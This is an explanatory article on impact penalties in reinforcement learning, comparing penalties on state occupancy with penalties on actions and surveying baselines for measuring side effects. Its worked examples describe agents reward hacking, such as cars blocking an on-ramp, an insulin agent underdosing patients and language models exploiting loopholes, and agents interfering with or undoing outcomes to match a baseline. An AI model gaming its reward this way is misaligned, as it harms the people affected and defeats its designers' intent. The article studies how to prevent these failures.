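# Penalising an AI agent for shifting which states occur, compared with a baseline

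## What does it mean to penalise a shift in which states occur?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by giving it a score, called the reward, for what it does. Over many trials, the agent settles on whatever behaviour collects the most reward. People write the reward by hand or fit it to human judgements, and it usually leaves out things that people care about. One remedy is an impact penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the difference between what the agent brings about and what a baseline would have brought about. The baseline can be the agent doing nothing, or some other way of behaving that people already trust.

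*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an example that later work often returns to. A robot has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. It is rewarded only for moving the box, so it scores higher if it knocks the vase over and arrives a second earlier than if it goes round. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every disruption in advance. Breaking the vase is a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not require.

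Distance from a baseline can stand in for all the missing fines if side effects are bad on average. Amodei and colleagues expect that they are, because the existing state of a room or a city may already reflect what people want. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else in the environment. Designers do fairly well on the first part, since the task is what they have in mind. The second part has to cover whatever could go wrong outside the task, and a penalty on large changes is a coarse approximation to it.

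### States, policies and occupancy

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. For the robot, a state might record where the robot is, where the box is and whether the vase is whole. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which training adjusts, gives the probability of each action in each state.

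Later rewards count for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps from the start by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\left(\bar r_0 + \gamma\, \bar r_1 + \gamma^2\, \bar r_2 + \cdots\right)$$

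Here $\bar r_t$ is the expected reward at step $t$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one, so the return is a weighted average of these expected rewards.

The same weights can measure how a policy spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\, p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right)$$

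Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. Summing over actions gives each state's share, $\mu_\pi(s)$. The shares sum to one, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution, as *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) notes. If the robot is halted with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, including the first, then $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the probability that it halts in state $s$. Some authors drop the factor $1-\gamma$, which changes only the scale.

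Return and occupancy fit together in a simple identity, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use as the starting point for their own penalty:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The proof of the identity takes the rewards that the definition of return adds up in order of time and groups them by state and action instead. The occupancy measure is the total weight that each group receives.

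Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, including the one the designer intended but failed to write down. Policies with similar occupancies also earn similar returns. If every reward is between -1 and 1, their returns differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancies. So an agent whose occupancy stays near that of a trusted policy cannot do much worse than that policy, or much better, on any reward of bounded size.

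The description also loses nothing important about the policy. *AutoQD* (2025) notes that, under standard assumptions, policies and state-action occupancy measures match one to one. In any state the agent visits, the policy's probability of choosing an action is the share of that state-action pair divided by the total share of the state.

### The general objective

An agent with an impact penalty maximises

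$$J(\pi, R) - \lambda\, D(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_b)$$

where $\mu_b$ is the occupancy measure of the baseline, $D$ is the deviation measure (the formula for the distance) and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Baselines come in several types, from the starting state to a full working policy. Lindner and colleagues treat the choice of baseline, deviation measure and weight as the main design decisions. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add a requirement that the formula hides: the agent needs a model of the world good enough to predict what its actions will change.

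The penalty has a weight, $\lambda$, because some tasks require damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but making an omelette requires breaking eggs, whereas the robot can reach the far side of the room without breaking the vase. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much reward it carried. A penalty can allow it, because the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, while the second or so that the robot saves by breaking the vase does not outweigh the penalty for doing so. This works only if some value of $\lambda$ separates the two cases, and in many of the gridworld runs in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), no such value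 exists for an occupancy penalty.

The penalty also changes the kind of problem the agent solves. By the return identity, plain return is linear in occupancy. The occupancies that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this polytope is the convex hull of the occupancies of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, so maximising plain return leads to a corner, and small errors in the reward can decide which one. A convex (bowl-shaped) penalty with its minimum at the baseline can move the best solution into the interior. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) studies the wider class of problems whose objective is a convex function of occupancy. The KL divergence from a fixed occupancy measure is one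 such function, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes in the case of imitating an expert.

KL divergence and χ² divergence are the two deviation measures that matter most for occupancy penalties. Both depend on the density ratio, the agent's occupancy of a state divided by the baseline's. Writing $\mu$ for the agent's occupancy and $\nu$ for the baseline's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \sum_s \mu(s) \log \frac{\mu(s)}{\nu(s)}$$

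$$\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \sum_s \mu(s)\left(\frac{\mu(s)}{\nu(s)} - 1\right) = \sum_s \frac{(\mu(s)-\nu(s))^2}{\nu(s)}$$

The sums can run over state-action pairs instead. Both divergences are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and both generally change if the agent and the baseline swap places. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so χ² gives a much larger penalty than KL when the agent often visits states that the baseline hardly ever visits. Both are infinite if the agent spends any time in a state that the baseline never enters.

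### A vase that breaks more often

Take a world with only two states, vase intact and vase broken. The vase starts intact and breaks with probability $p$ at each step, and once broken it stays broken. It is still whole at step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^t$, so the discounted share of time in the broken state comes to

$$\mu(\text{broken}) = \frac{\gamma p}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}$$

Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the vase has a 1% chance of breaking at each step under the baseline, perhaps because of a cat. The share of time in the broken state is then $0.009/0.109$, or about 0.083. A hurried robot raises the chance to 5% and the share to $0.045/0.145$, or about 0.310. The shares are much higher than the chances per step because a broken vase counts again at every later step. If someone replaced the vase one step after each break, the robot's share would be only about 0.04. Occupancy therefore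 gives more weight to lasting damage without a separate rule about permanence.

Suppose the designer's true reward takes off one point for every step in which the vase is broken. By the return identity, the vase costs 0.083 under the baseline and 0.310 with the robot. The reward that the robot trains on has no such term, so the difference of 0.23 does not register there. It does register in the penalty. The density ratio is 3.76 for the broken state and 0.75 for the intact one, which gives

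$$\chi^2 = 0.310 \times 3.76 + 0.690 \times 0.75 - 1 \approx 0.68$$

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.310 \ln 3.76 + 0.690 \ln 0.75 \approx 0.21$$

Suppose the hurried route adds 0.1 to the robot's return, and a careful route leaves the vase as safe as under the baseline. The careful route scores higher under a χ² penalty once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.15, but under a KL penalty only once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.47. A penalty weight therefore means little unless we also know the deviation measure.

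The two measures differ in more than scale. The table repeats the calculation for a robot that smashes the vase on its first step and for the original hurried robot in a calmer house, where the baseline chance of breakage is 0.1% per step.

| Chance of breakage per step (baseline, agent) | Broken share, baseline | Broken share, agent | Density ratio, broken state | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
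| 1%, 5% | 0.083 | 0.310 | 3.8 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 1%, 100% | 0.083 | 0.900 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 1.93 |
| 0.1%, 5% | 0.009 | 0.310 | 34.8 | 10.3 | 0.85 |

Smashing the vase at once is by far the biggest departure from the baseline when measured by KL. The biggest when measured by χ² is the hurried robot in the calm house, where broken vases are very rare. Both orderings are valid, because KL depends more on how much of the agent's time has moved, while χ² depends more on how unusual the states it has moved to are.

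### Where the idea came from

*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) describes an early version of this penalty, which predates the vase example. In it, an AI writes the source code of a second AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The first AI can then compare two probability distributions over future worlds, one in which the code arrives and one in which it does not, and is penalised for the difference. Armstrong noted that KL divergence would not work on these distributions directly. A world either contains the second AI or does not, so the worlds that are likely in one distribution are very unlikely in the other, and the density ratio becomes extremely large. He proposed grouping similar worlds together before comparing them.

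Amodei and colleagues brought the idea into mainstream machine learning under the name "impact regularizer". They first considered penalising the distance between the present state and the starting state, but rejected this because the agent would then resist every change, including natural changes and those made by other people. Their second version compares the future state, or the distribution over future states, under the agent's policy with what would follow if the agent acted very passively, so it already penalises a shift in which states occur. But passivity is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box is not really passive. They therefore suggested replacing inaction with a policy known to be safe but less effective at the task, and looking for improvements from there.

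Two lines of research have since taken up these two suggestions, though not explicitly. Work on side effects mostly kept the passive baseline. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give an AI a goal minus a weighted penalty. One version of the penalty is the most that switching the AI on, rather than leaving it off, changes the probability of any coarsely described world. They bound the goal but not the penalty, so no number of paperclips can outweigh an enormous impact. Krakovna and colleagues adapted the scheme so that a small gridworld agent could learn from it. At each step, the agent receives the task reward minus a weighted distance between the current state and a baseline state for the same moment.

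The other line concerns reward hacking, which can arise when the proxy reward an agent trains on differs from the true reward its designer intends. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a working reference policy, such as one that imitates human behaviour. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars earn reward for the average speed of traffic, which goes with short journeys among human drivers. The trained cars instead block a motorway on-ramp, so the main road flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the reference policy has almost no occupancy in these states, and nobody had grounds to trust the proxy there. Laidlaw and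 colleagues therefore subtract $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_b)}$ from the proxy return and prove a lower bound on the true return that has the same form. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) continues this line and also uses density ratios against a reference policy.

Researchers working on side effects and on reward hacking mostly treat the two problems as separate. Amodei and colleagues class both as cases of a wrong objective, but give each its own section and remedies, and discuss the impact regulariser only under side effects. Laidlaw and colleagues mention impact regularisation once, in a list of other approaches to reward hacking. But the problems overlap. Lindner and colleagues' examples of side effects include an agent that exploits a video game's scoring, which most people would call reward hacking. The objectives used for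 the two problems also share a form: reward minus a weighted distance from what a baseline would have produced. This shared form is the reason for reading the two literatures together, though the connection is an interpretation that neither group has proved as a theorem.

The parallel also has limits, because the baseline has a different role in each case. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that in the side-effects literature the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. For Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference policy is both what the agent should stay near and what it should outperform. The distances differ too, since Krakovna and colleagues compare two states at the same moment, while an occupancy measure pools all moments together. If a baseline robot spends its mornings in the kitchen and its afternoons in the hall,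 and an agent does the reverse, their occupancies almost coincide over many days with little discounting, yet the two are never in the same room at the same time. A penalty on occupancy would be close to zero, while a step-by-step penalty on the robot's position would be large throughout. A result about one kind of penalty therefore needs a separate argument before it applies to the other.

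## Why compare the states an agent visits and not the actions it chooses?

The most widely used penalty of this family compares actions. Developers apply it when they train language models on human preferences, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the proxy reward. The language model then trains on that reward minus a charge for departing from the model it started as, which is the reference policy here. The charge is an action-distribution penalty:

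$$A(\pi) = \sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_b(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The formula takes the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and those of the reference policy $\pi_b$ in each state, then averages these divergences, weighting each state by how much time the agent spends there. A state adds nothing to the penalty if the agent acts there as the reference policy would, even if the reference policy would rarely reach that state.

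The chain rule for KL divergence shows exactly what this leaves out:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) \,\|\, \mu_b(s,a)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_\pi(s) \,\|\, \mu_b(s)\big) + A(\pi)$$

The left side is an occupancy penalty on state-action pairs. It equals the shift in states plus the action penalty, so a designer who penalises only actions leaves out the shift in states. This matters if that shift can be large when $A(\pi)$ is small.

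Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a coastal road beside a cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road, while the proxy reward is higher for arriving quickly. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn towards the edge hardly changes the car's action probabilities but greatly changes where the car ends up. A penalty on changes in action probabilities that was heavy enough to rule out that turn would also rule out driving a little faster. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, a 2023 workshop paper that first set out this argument, attributes the problem to some actions having a disproportionate effect on the agent's state.

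Penalising actions also causes difficulty when the reference policy imitates people, because its choices are sensible in the states people visit but may be arbitrary elsewhere. One unusual action can take the agent to an unfamiliar state, and from then on the penalty pulls it towards choices there is no reason to trust.

### The four-state example

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the argument into a proof using an environment with four states. Two exist only to make the proxy look reasonable. The agent can never leave them, and the true and proxy rewards agree in both, at +1 in one and −1 in the other. The third is a good state, where the true reward is +1 and the proxy reward is −1. The fourth is a trap, where the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is +1. In the good state, the agent can either stay or move to the trap, which it can never leave.

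Let the discount factor be 0.99. The reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step, and a new policy leaves with a probability of 2%. Of the runs that begin in either the good state or the trap, 99.5% begin in the good state. If the agent leaves with probability $q$ per step, the good state's share of the time spent in these two states is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.995}{1 - 0.99\,(1-q)}$$

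This comes to 50% for the reference policy and 33.4% for the new one. The trap's share therefore rises from 50% to 66.6%. The action probabilities differ only in the good state, where

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} \approx 0.0039$$

The new policy spends a third of its time in the good state, so the action penalty averages about 0.0013 over the two states. The KL divergence between the two policies' shares of time in each state is 0.056. By the chain rule, the full penalty on state-action pairs is the sum of these two numbers, so the action penalty makes up only about 2% of it.

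Over the same two states, the new policy raises the average proxy reward by 0.33 and lowers the average true reward by the same amount. The new policy scores worse than the reference policy only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 254 with an action penalty, or about 5.9 with a penalty on state occupancy. The proof sets the leaving probabilities to $1-\gamma$ for the reference policy and $2(1-\gamma)$ for the new one, so we can repeat the calculation for shorter and longer horizons by changing $\gamma$.

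| Discount factor | Chance of leaving per step (reference, new) | Action KL in the good state | Trap's share under the new policy | Weight needed, action KL | Weight needed, state-occupancy KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10%, 20% | 0.044 | 66.1% | 21 | 6.1 |
| 0.99 | 1%, 2% | 0.0039 | 66.6% | 254 | 5.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.00039 | 66.7% | 2,580 | 5.9 |

The harm is almost the same in every row, but the action penalty falls to roughly a tenth each time the horizon becomes ten times longer. These weights rule out only doubling the chance of leaving. Close to the reference policy, both KL penalties grow so slowly that a small enough step towards the trap would still gain the agent more reward than it loses to the penalty. The square-root χ² penalty used in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee does not grow this slowly.

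### The general theorem

The four-state environment proves a theorem about a whole class of penalties. An f-divergence compares two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio between their probabilities, and both KL and χ² are f-divergences. Suppose the agent maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - g\Big(\sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\, D_f\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_b(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big)$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, $D_f$ is any f-divergence and $g$ is any strictly increasing function with $g(0) = 0$. Choose any correlation between 0 and 1 for the true and proxy rewards, measured over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that some environment and pair of rewards with that correlation allow a policy to beat the reference policy on this objective while earning less true reward. No action penalty of this form can therefore guarantee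 an improvement in true reward. Squaring the penalty, taking its root or multiplying it by a thousand does not help, because the proof moves the discount factor closer to 1 until the penalty is too small again.

The theorem shows that for any penalty chosen in advance, there is an environment where that penalty fails. In any single row of the table, a large enough weight would have stopped the new policy, so the theorem leaves open whether a designer who knows the environment could find a suitable weight.

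A large weight can also block improvements. In an earlier version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that both problems can occur in the same environment. A policy with an arbitrarily small action penalty can lose almost the whole possible range of true return, while every optimal policy has an arbitrarily large penalty.

A two-state environment like the one they use to illustrate this result shows how it happens. The agent earns nothing in the starting state and one point per step in the second state, which it never leaves. The discount factor is again 0.99, and the reference policy crosses with a probability of 5% per step, for a return of 0.83. A slower policy that crosses with a probability of 1% per step earns only 0.50, and its action penalty is 0.012. The best policy crosses at once and earns 0.99, but its action penalty is 0.030, more than twice as large. The order reverses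 when the policies are compared by occupancy. Relative to the reference policy, the slower policy shifts 33% of its time from one state to the other, while the best policy shifts only 16%.

Laidlaw and colleagues note that the earlier bound on differences in return has a counterpart for actions, but with an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit on action divergence has to be a hundred times tighter than one on occupancy divergence to give the same guarantee.

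### Insulin doses and blood glucose

Comparing states and comparing actions can give different results even when no single action is dramatic. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator in which the agent sets insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy reward measures the cost of treatment. The reference policy imitates a standard dosing controller.

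An agent that slightly reduces each dose saves money and acts much as the controller would at every step. But the shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's blood glucose settles at levels the controller seldom allows. Comparing the time spent at each glucose level therefore reveals a large difference that comparing doses step by step would show as small. In training runs on this simulator, occupancy KL also identified reward hacking more reliably than action KL.

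### Where the two penalties coincide

If action penalties are this weak, we need to explain why they have long been used to train language models. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is because an action penalty in ordinary RLHF is already an occupancy penalty.

Most RLHF treats the whole response as one action. The training program draws a prompt, the model writes a response and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit. The model does not affect which prompt comes next, so the occupancy of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given the prompt. The prompt's probability is the same under both policies, so it cancels from the density ratio and leaves only the ratio of the two response probabilities. This makes the occupancy and action penalties equal for every f-divergence. Laidlaw and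 colleagues could therefore penalise responses in their language model experiment without estimating occupancy separately.

The other way to describe the same training is to treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. The model now takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the next state. Even so, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL penalties agree up to a constant:

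$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_b) = \frac{A(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, so each action in a given state has exactly one result, and that only one sequence of actions can lead to each state. Text generation meets both conditions, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and a text contains the whole sequence of tokens that produced it. The density ratio of a text is therefore the product of the ratios for its tokens, and the logarithm in KL turns that product into a sum. The constant $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a change to an early token counts again in every longer text that contains it. The result does not hold for χ², which has no logarithm to turn the product into a sum.

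Few other environments meet these conditions. A robot can reach the same corner of a room by many routes, and in the four-state example the agent can enter the trap at any step.

### Tools, random results and full histories

Language models increasingly work as agents that run code, search the web and edit files over many turns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists several ways this differs from writing a single response. The effect of an action on the outside world is usually unknown and may be random, the reward may come much later, and the environment keeps its own state, so some actions may be irreversible. Some tools are more predictable. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats external tools for mathematics as deterministic and describes random, unknown transitions as the harder case.

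Yet randomness alone does not separate the two penalties. Suppose the state is the full history, meaning everything the agent has written and everything the tools have returned. The probability of a history is a product of the agent's choice probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment responds to a given history and action in the same way whichever policy chose the action, so its probabilities cancel:

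$$\frac{\mu_\pi(h)}{\mu_b(h)} = \prod_i \frac{\pi(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid h_i)}$$

Here $h$ is a history and $h_i$ is the part of it before action $a_i$. Only action ratios remain, so the KL equality still holds. The equality depends on each state having one history, and determinism is one way to ensure this when a state consists only of the agent's own tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes the related fact that, without discounting, the sum of the action KL over the states of an episode equals the KL divergence between whole trajectories.

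Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) rely on the same cancellation in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. They adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They replace DPO's limit on how far the action probabilities move with a KL penalty on state-action occupancy, which they argue can steer an agent back towards familiar states after a mistake. But their state is the task instruction plus everything that has happened since, so the unknown transition probabilities cancel in the training objective, leaving only the action ratios.

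The occupancy penalty remains there as weights that favour early steps. In a ten-step episode with a discount factor of 0.9, the first action has weight 1, the sixth 0.37 and the tenth 0.06. In trials with two models of about 7 billion parameters on simulated shopping, science and household tasks, the method beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons when the training data were noisy. The gains were at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores measure task success, so we can learn little from them about reward hacking or side effects.

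The penalties differ if the state is instead the condition of the outside world, such as the files on a disk or the balance of an account. Many histories can leave the same files on a disk, and an occupancy penalty on the disk's contents treats them as one state. In the four-state example, if each history counts as a separate state, entering the trap at step 3 and entering it at step 50 are different outcomes. The KL penalty over the good state and the trap is then 0.131, a hundred times the action penalty. If all histories that end in the trap count as one state, the penalty is 0.058.

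Pooling can hide differences between two distributions but cannot create them, so it never raises a KL divergence. An action penalty with weight $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ is therefore at least as strict as a KL penalty on state-action occupancy with weight $\lambda$. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, where the penalty is fixed before the discount factor is chosen. However, an action penalty with such a large weight does not distinguish important changes from trivial ones. If an agent is equally unlikely at first to reword a comment in its code and to delete a backup, then making either action twenty times as likely incurs the same penalty. A penalty on the contents of the disk could ignore the comment and count the missing backup, provided the designer defines the state to include backups but not comments.

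When language agents are trained, the state is commonly close to the full history. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) defines the standard multi-turn state as all earlier prompts and responses, with a KL penalty between trajectories. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses a reference policy to regularise an agent that interacts repeatedly with an external environment. In *RLFactory* (2025), a framework for training models to use tools, the tools' outputs become part of the state but do not enter the training loss, so a KL term in that loss would count only the tokens the model wrote.

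### Recent trials with language-model agents

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a multi-turn language agent with a penalty for shifting its occupancy of world states away from a baseline. Two papers on training teams of language-model agents come fairly close, since both explicitly analyse this shift. But *SAT* (2026) controls it by capping the action KL in every state, and *TeamTR* (2026) by capping the average KL per token.

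Under the cap in *SAT*, the bound on the loss from one update grows quickly with the horizon. It contains the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,800 at a discount factor of 0.99. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be far smaller. *SAT* also compares each updated agent with the version just before that update, so many small permitted updates could add up to move the agent far from the original model.

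The choice of comparison policy also has practical effects. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trained computer-using agents with a small bonus for making new, successful tool calls. A KL penalty towards the original model cancelled the bonus, because at each step it pulled the agent back more than the bonus moved it. The training runs therefore used a KL penalty towards the policy that had generated the latest batch of attempts, which let the agent learn to use its tools but gave up a fixed reference point.

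Some evidence suggests that action penalties do little against reward hacking in language models. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in environments with loopholes and tested several ways of restraining them. A KL penalty towards a reference model, a bonus for randomness and periodic resets of part of the model each changed behaviour only marginally. This fits the theory, but none of the three methods acts on states, so the result cannot show that a state-based penalty would have done better.

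A penalty based on states does not need a baseline. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise a step whenever its observation has already appeared in the same episode. On simulated household and shopping tasks, their agents succeeded more often and made fewer invalid or repeated moves. This penalty has almost the opposite purpose to an impact penalty, since it drives the agent towards new states instead of keeping it near familiar ones.

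*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) defines states for text by using a parser to sort many differently worded responses into a small number of states by meaning. It then applies the KL-regularised objective to transitions between those states. There are few enough states to measure the transition probabilities of both the trained agent and its reference policy. An occupancy penalty for language agents would need some grouping of this kind. But the paper's objective still compares the two policies one state at a time, so it remains an action penalty in form, with the choice of the next state as the action.

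## What should the agent be compared with?

Work on side effects has mostly compared the actual state with one of three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. To write all three in the same notation, let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at step $t$ if the agent follows its own policy for the first $k$ steps and then does nothing. The actual state is $s_t^{(t)}$, and the penalty at each step is $\lambda$ times its distance from the chosen baseline.

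| Baseline | Baseline state at step $t$ | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$ | A record of the first state |
| Inaction | $s_t^{(0)}$ | A simulation from the first step in which the agent never acts |
| Stepwise inaction | $s_t^{(t-1)}$ | A simulation of one idle step from the previous state |

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note that each choice of baseline assumes something different about why the environment is worth protecting. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange them well. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people do when a robot starts working among them.

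A small example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a grid of squares that the agent crosses one at a time, with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps. To compare the baselines numerically, suppose the vase would break at step 4 if left alone, the agent can take it off at step 2, and a vase put back at step 3 breaks at step 6. Suppose also that the penalty is one point for every step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other.

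| Baseline | Do nothing | Save the vase | Save it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −17 | 50 | 35 |
| Inaction | 0 | 33 | 48 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0 | 49 | 48 |

Rollouts simulate what each action leads to later. In that row, the penalty is one point for each action that changes whether the vase eventually breaks.

### The starting state

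The starting state is the easiest baseline to obtain, and its use as a baseline predates the work on impact penalties. Some safe exploration methods, which try to prevent accidents during training, teach the agent a second policy for resetting the environment and reward the agent for returning to typical starting states.

The world changes by itself, so comparing it with its starting state can penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose moving hands take the world further from its starting state whatever the agent does. In the table, an agent that does nothing loses 17 points because the vase breaks, even though the agent didn't break it. The starting state gives the right result here only because the agent's task happens to be preventing the break.

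Krakovna and colleagues designed another gridworld, in which the starting-state baseline fails. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal square, and the sushi is irrelevant to the task. With a starting-state baseline, an eaten dish can count as damage, so the agent pushes the sushi off the belt before the customer gets it. This is interference, meaning that the agent stops a change it did not cause in order to stay near the baseline.

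Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn the idea into a formal test. Remove the task reward, so that only the penalty or bonus for side effects remains, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted total that a policy $\pi$ then collects from the start. There is an interference incentive if

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi_b}(s_0) \quad \text{for some policy } \pi$$

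where $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The reasoning is that an agent should depart from the default only for the sake of its task, so without a task it should have no reason to depart at all. The starting state fails this test in the vase example. Without the 50 points, saving the vase scores 0 and doing nothing scores −17.

The same paper shows that a bonus, as well as a penalty, can cause interference. Its agents earn extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. One example is a world with two states, where the default action leads irreversibly from the first to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gains by blocking that change unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to concern the second state as the first.

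In a version of the sushi gridworld where interfering required a detour, agents with this bonus took the detour and interfered in every episode. They stopped interfering when the bonus was defined relative to what would still be achievable after doing nothing. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the same change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode.

### A world in which the agent never acted

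The inaction baseline removes the incentive to take the sushi, because the customer eats it in the comparison world too. An idle agent reproduces the baseline, so its distance from it is zero at every step. Distance can't be negative, so no other policy can do better once the task reward is gone, at least where nothing happens by chance.

Computing this baseline requires a definition of doing nothing. The gridworlds have a no-op action for this, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The baseline policy takes the no-op at every step from the start of the episode.

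Armstrong and Levinstein define the baseline differently, as a world in which the AI never comes on. Like Armstrong's 2012 scheme, theirs uses a wire with a tiny chance of failure, but here the wire carries the signal that switches the AI on. The comparison uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so it does not depend on how likely the signal is to be blocked, and the designers can make that chance as small as they like and still expect to use the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein mention causal counterfactuals as an alternative but set them aside for simplicity.

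The two definitions can give different baselines. A robot standing still in a corridor is in the way, but if nobody had switched it on, it might still be in its box. Lindner and colleagues note that the mere presence of an agent can influence its environment. But using a world in which the AI fails to start is also complicated, because the people who built it will probably try again. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and think a separate adjustment could deal with it. They also suggest sealing the AI off so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions.

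Using inaction as the baseline creates a new problem. In the vase example, the vase breaks at step 4 of the comparison world, so an agent that saves it departs from the baseline at every later step. Keeping the vase safe scores 33, while putting it back on the belt after collecting the reward scores 48. In this behaviour, called offsetting, the agent undoes the task's good result to return to the baseline. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory agent that builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

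Offsetting becomes more attractive the longer the agent runs. In a 60-step episode, saving the vase and leaving it safe would score −7, which is worse than never touching it. An agent that works for years would also have to be compared with a world that nobody has observed since the agent's first day.

### Skipping only the last action

Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to remove this incentive. At each step, the penalty compares the result of the agent's action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the saved vase is part of the baseline from the next step on. The agent is penalised once for each change, when it makes it, and is never penalised for doing nothing.

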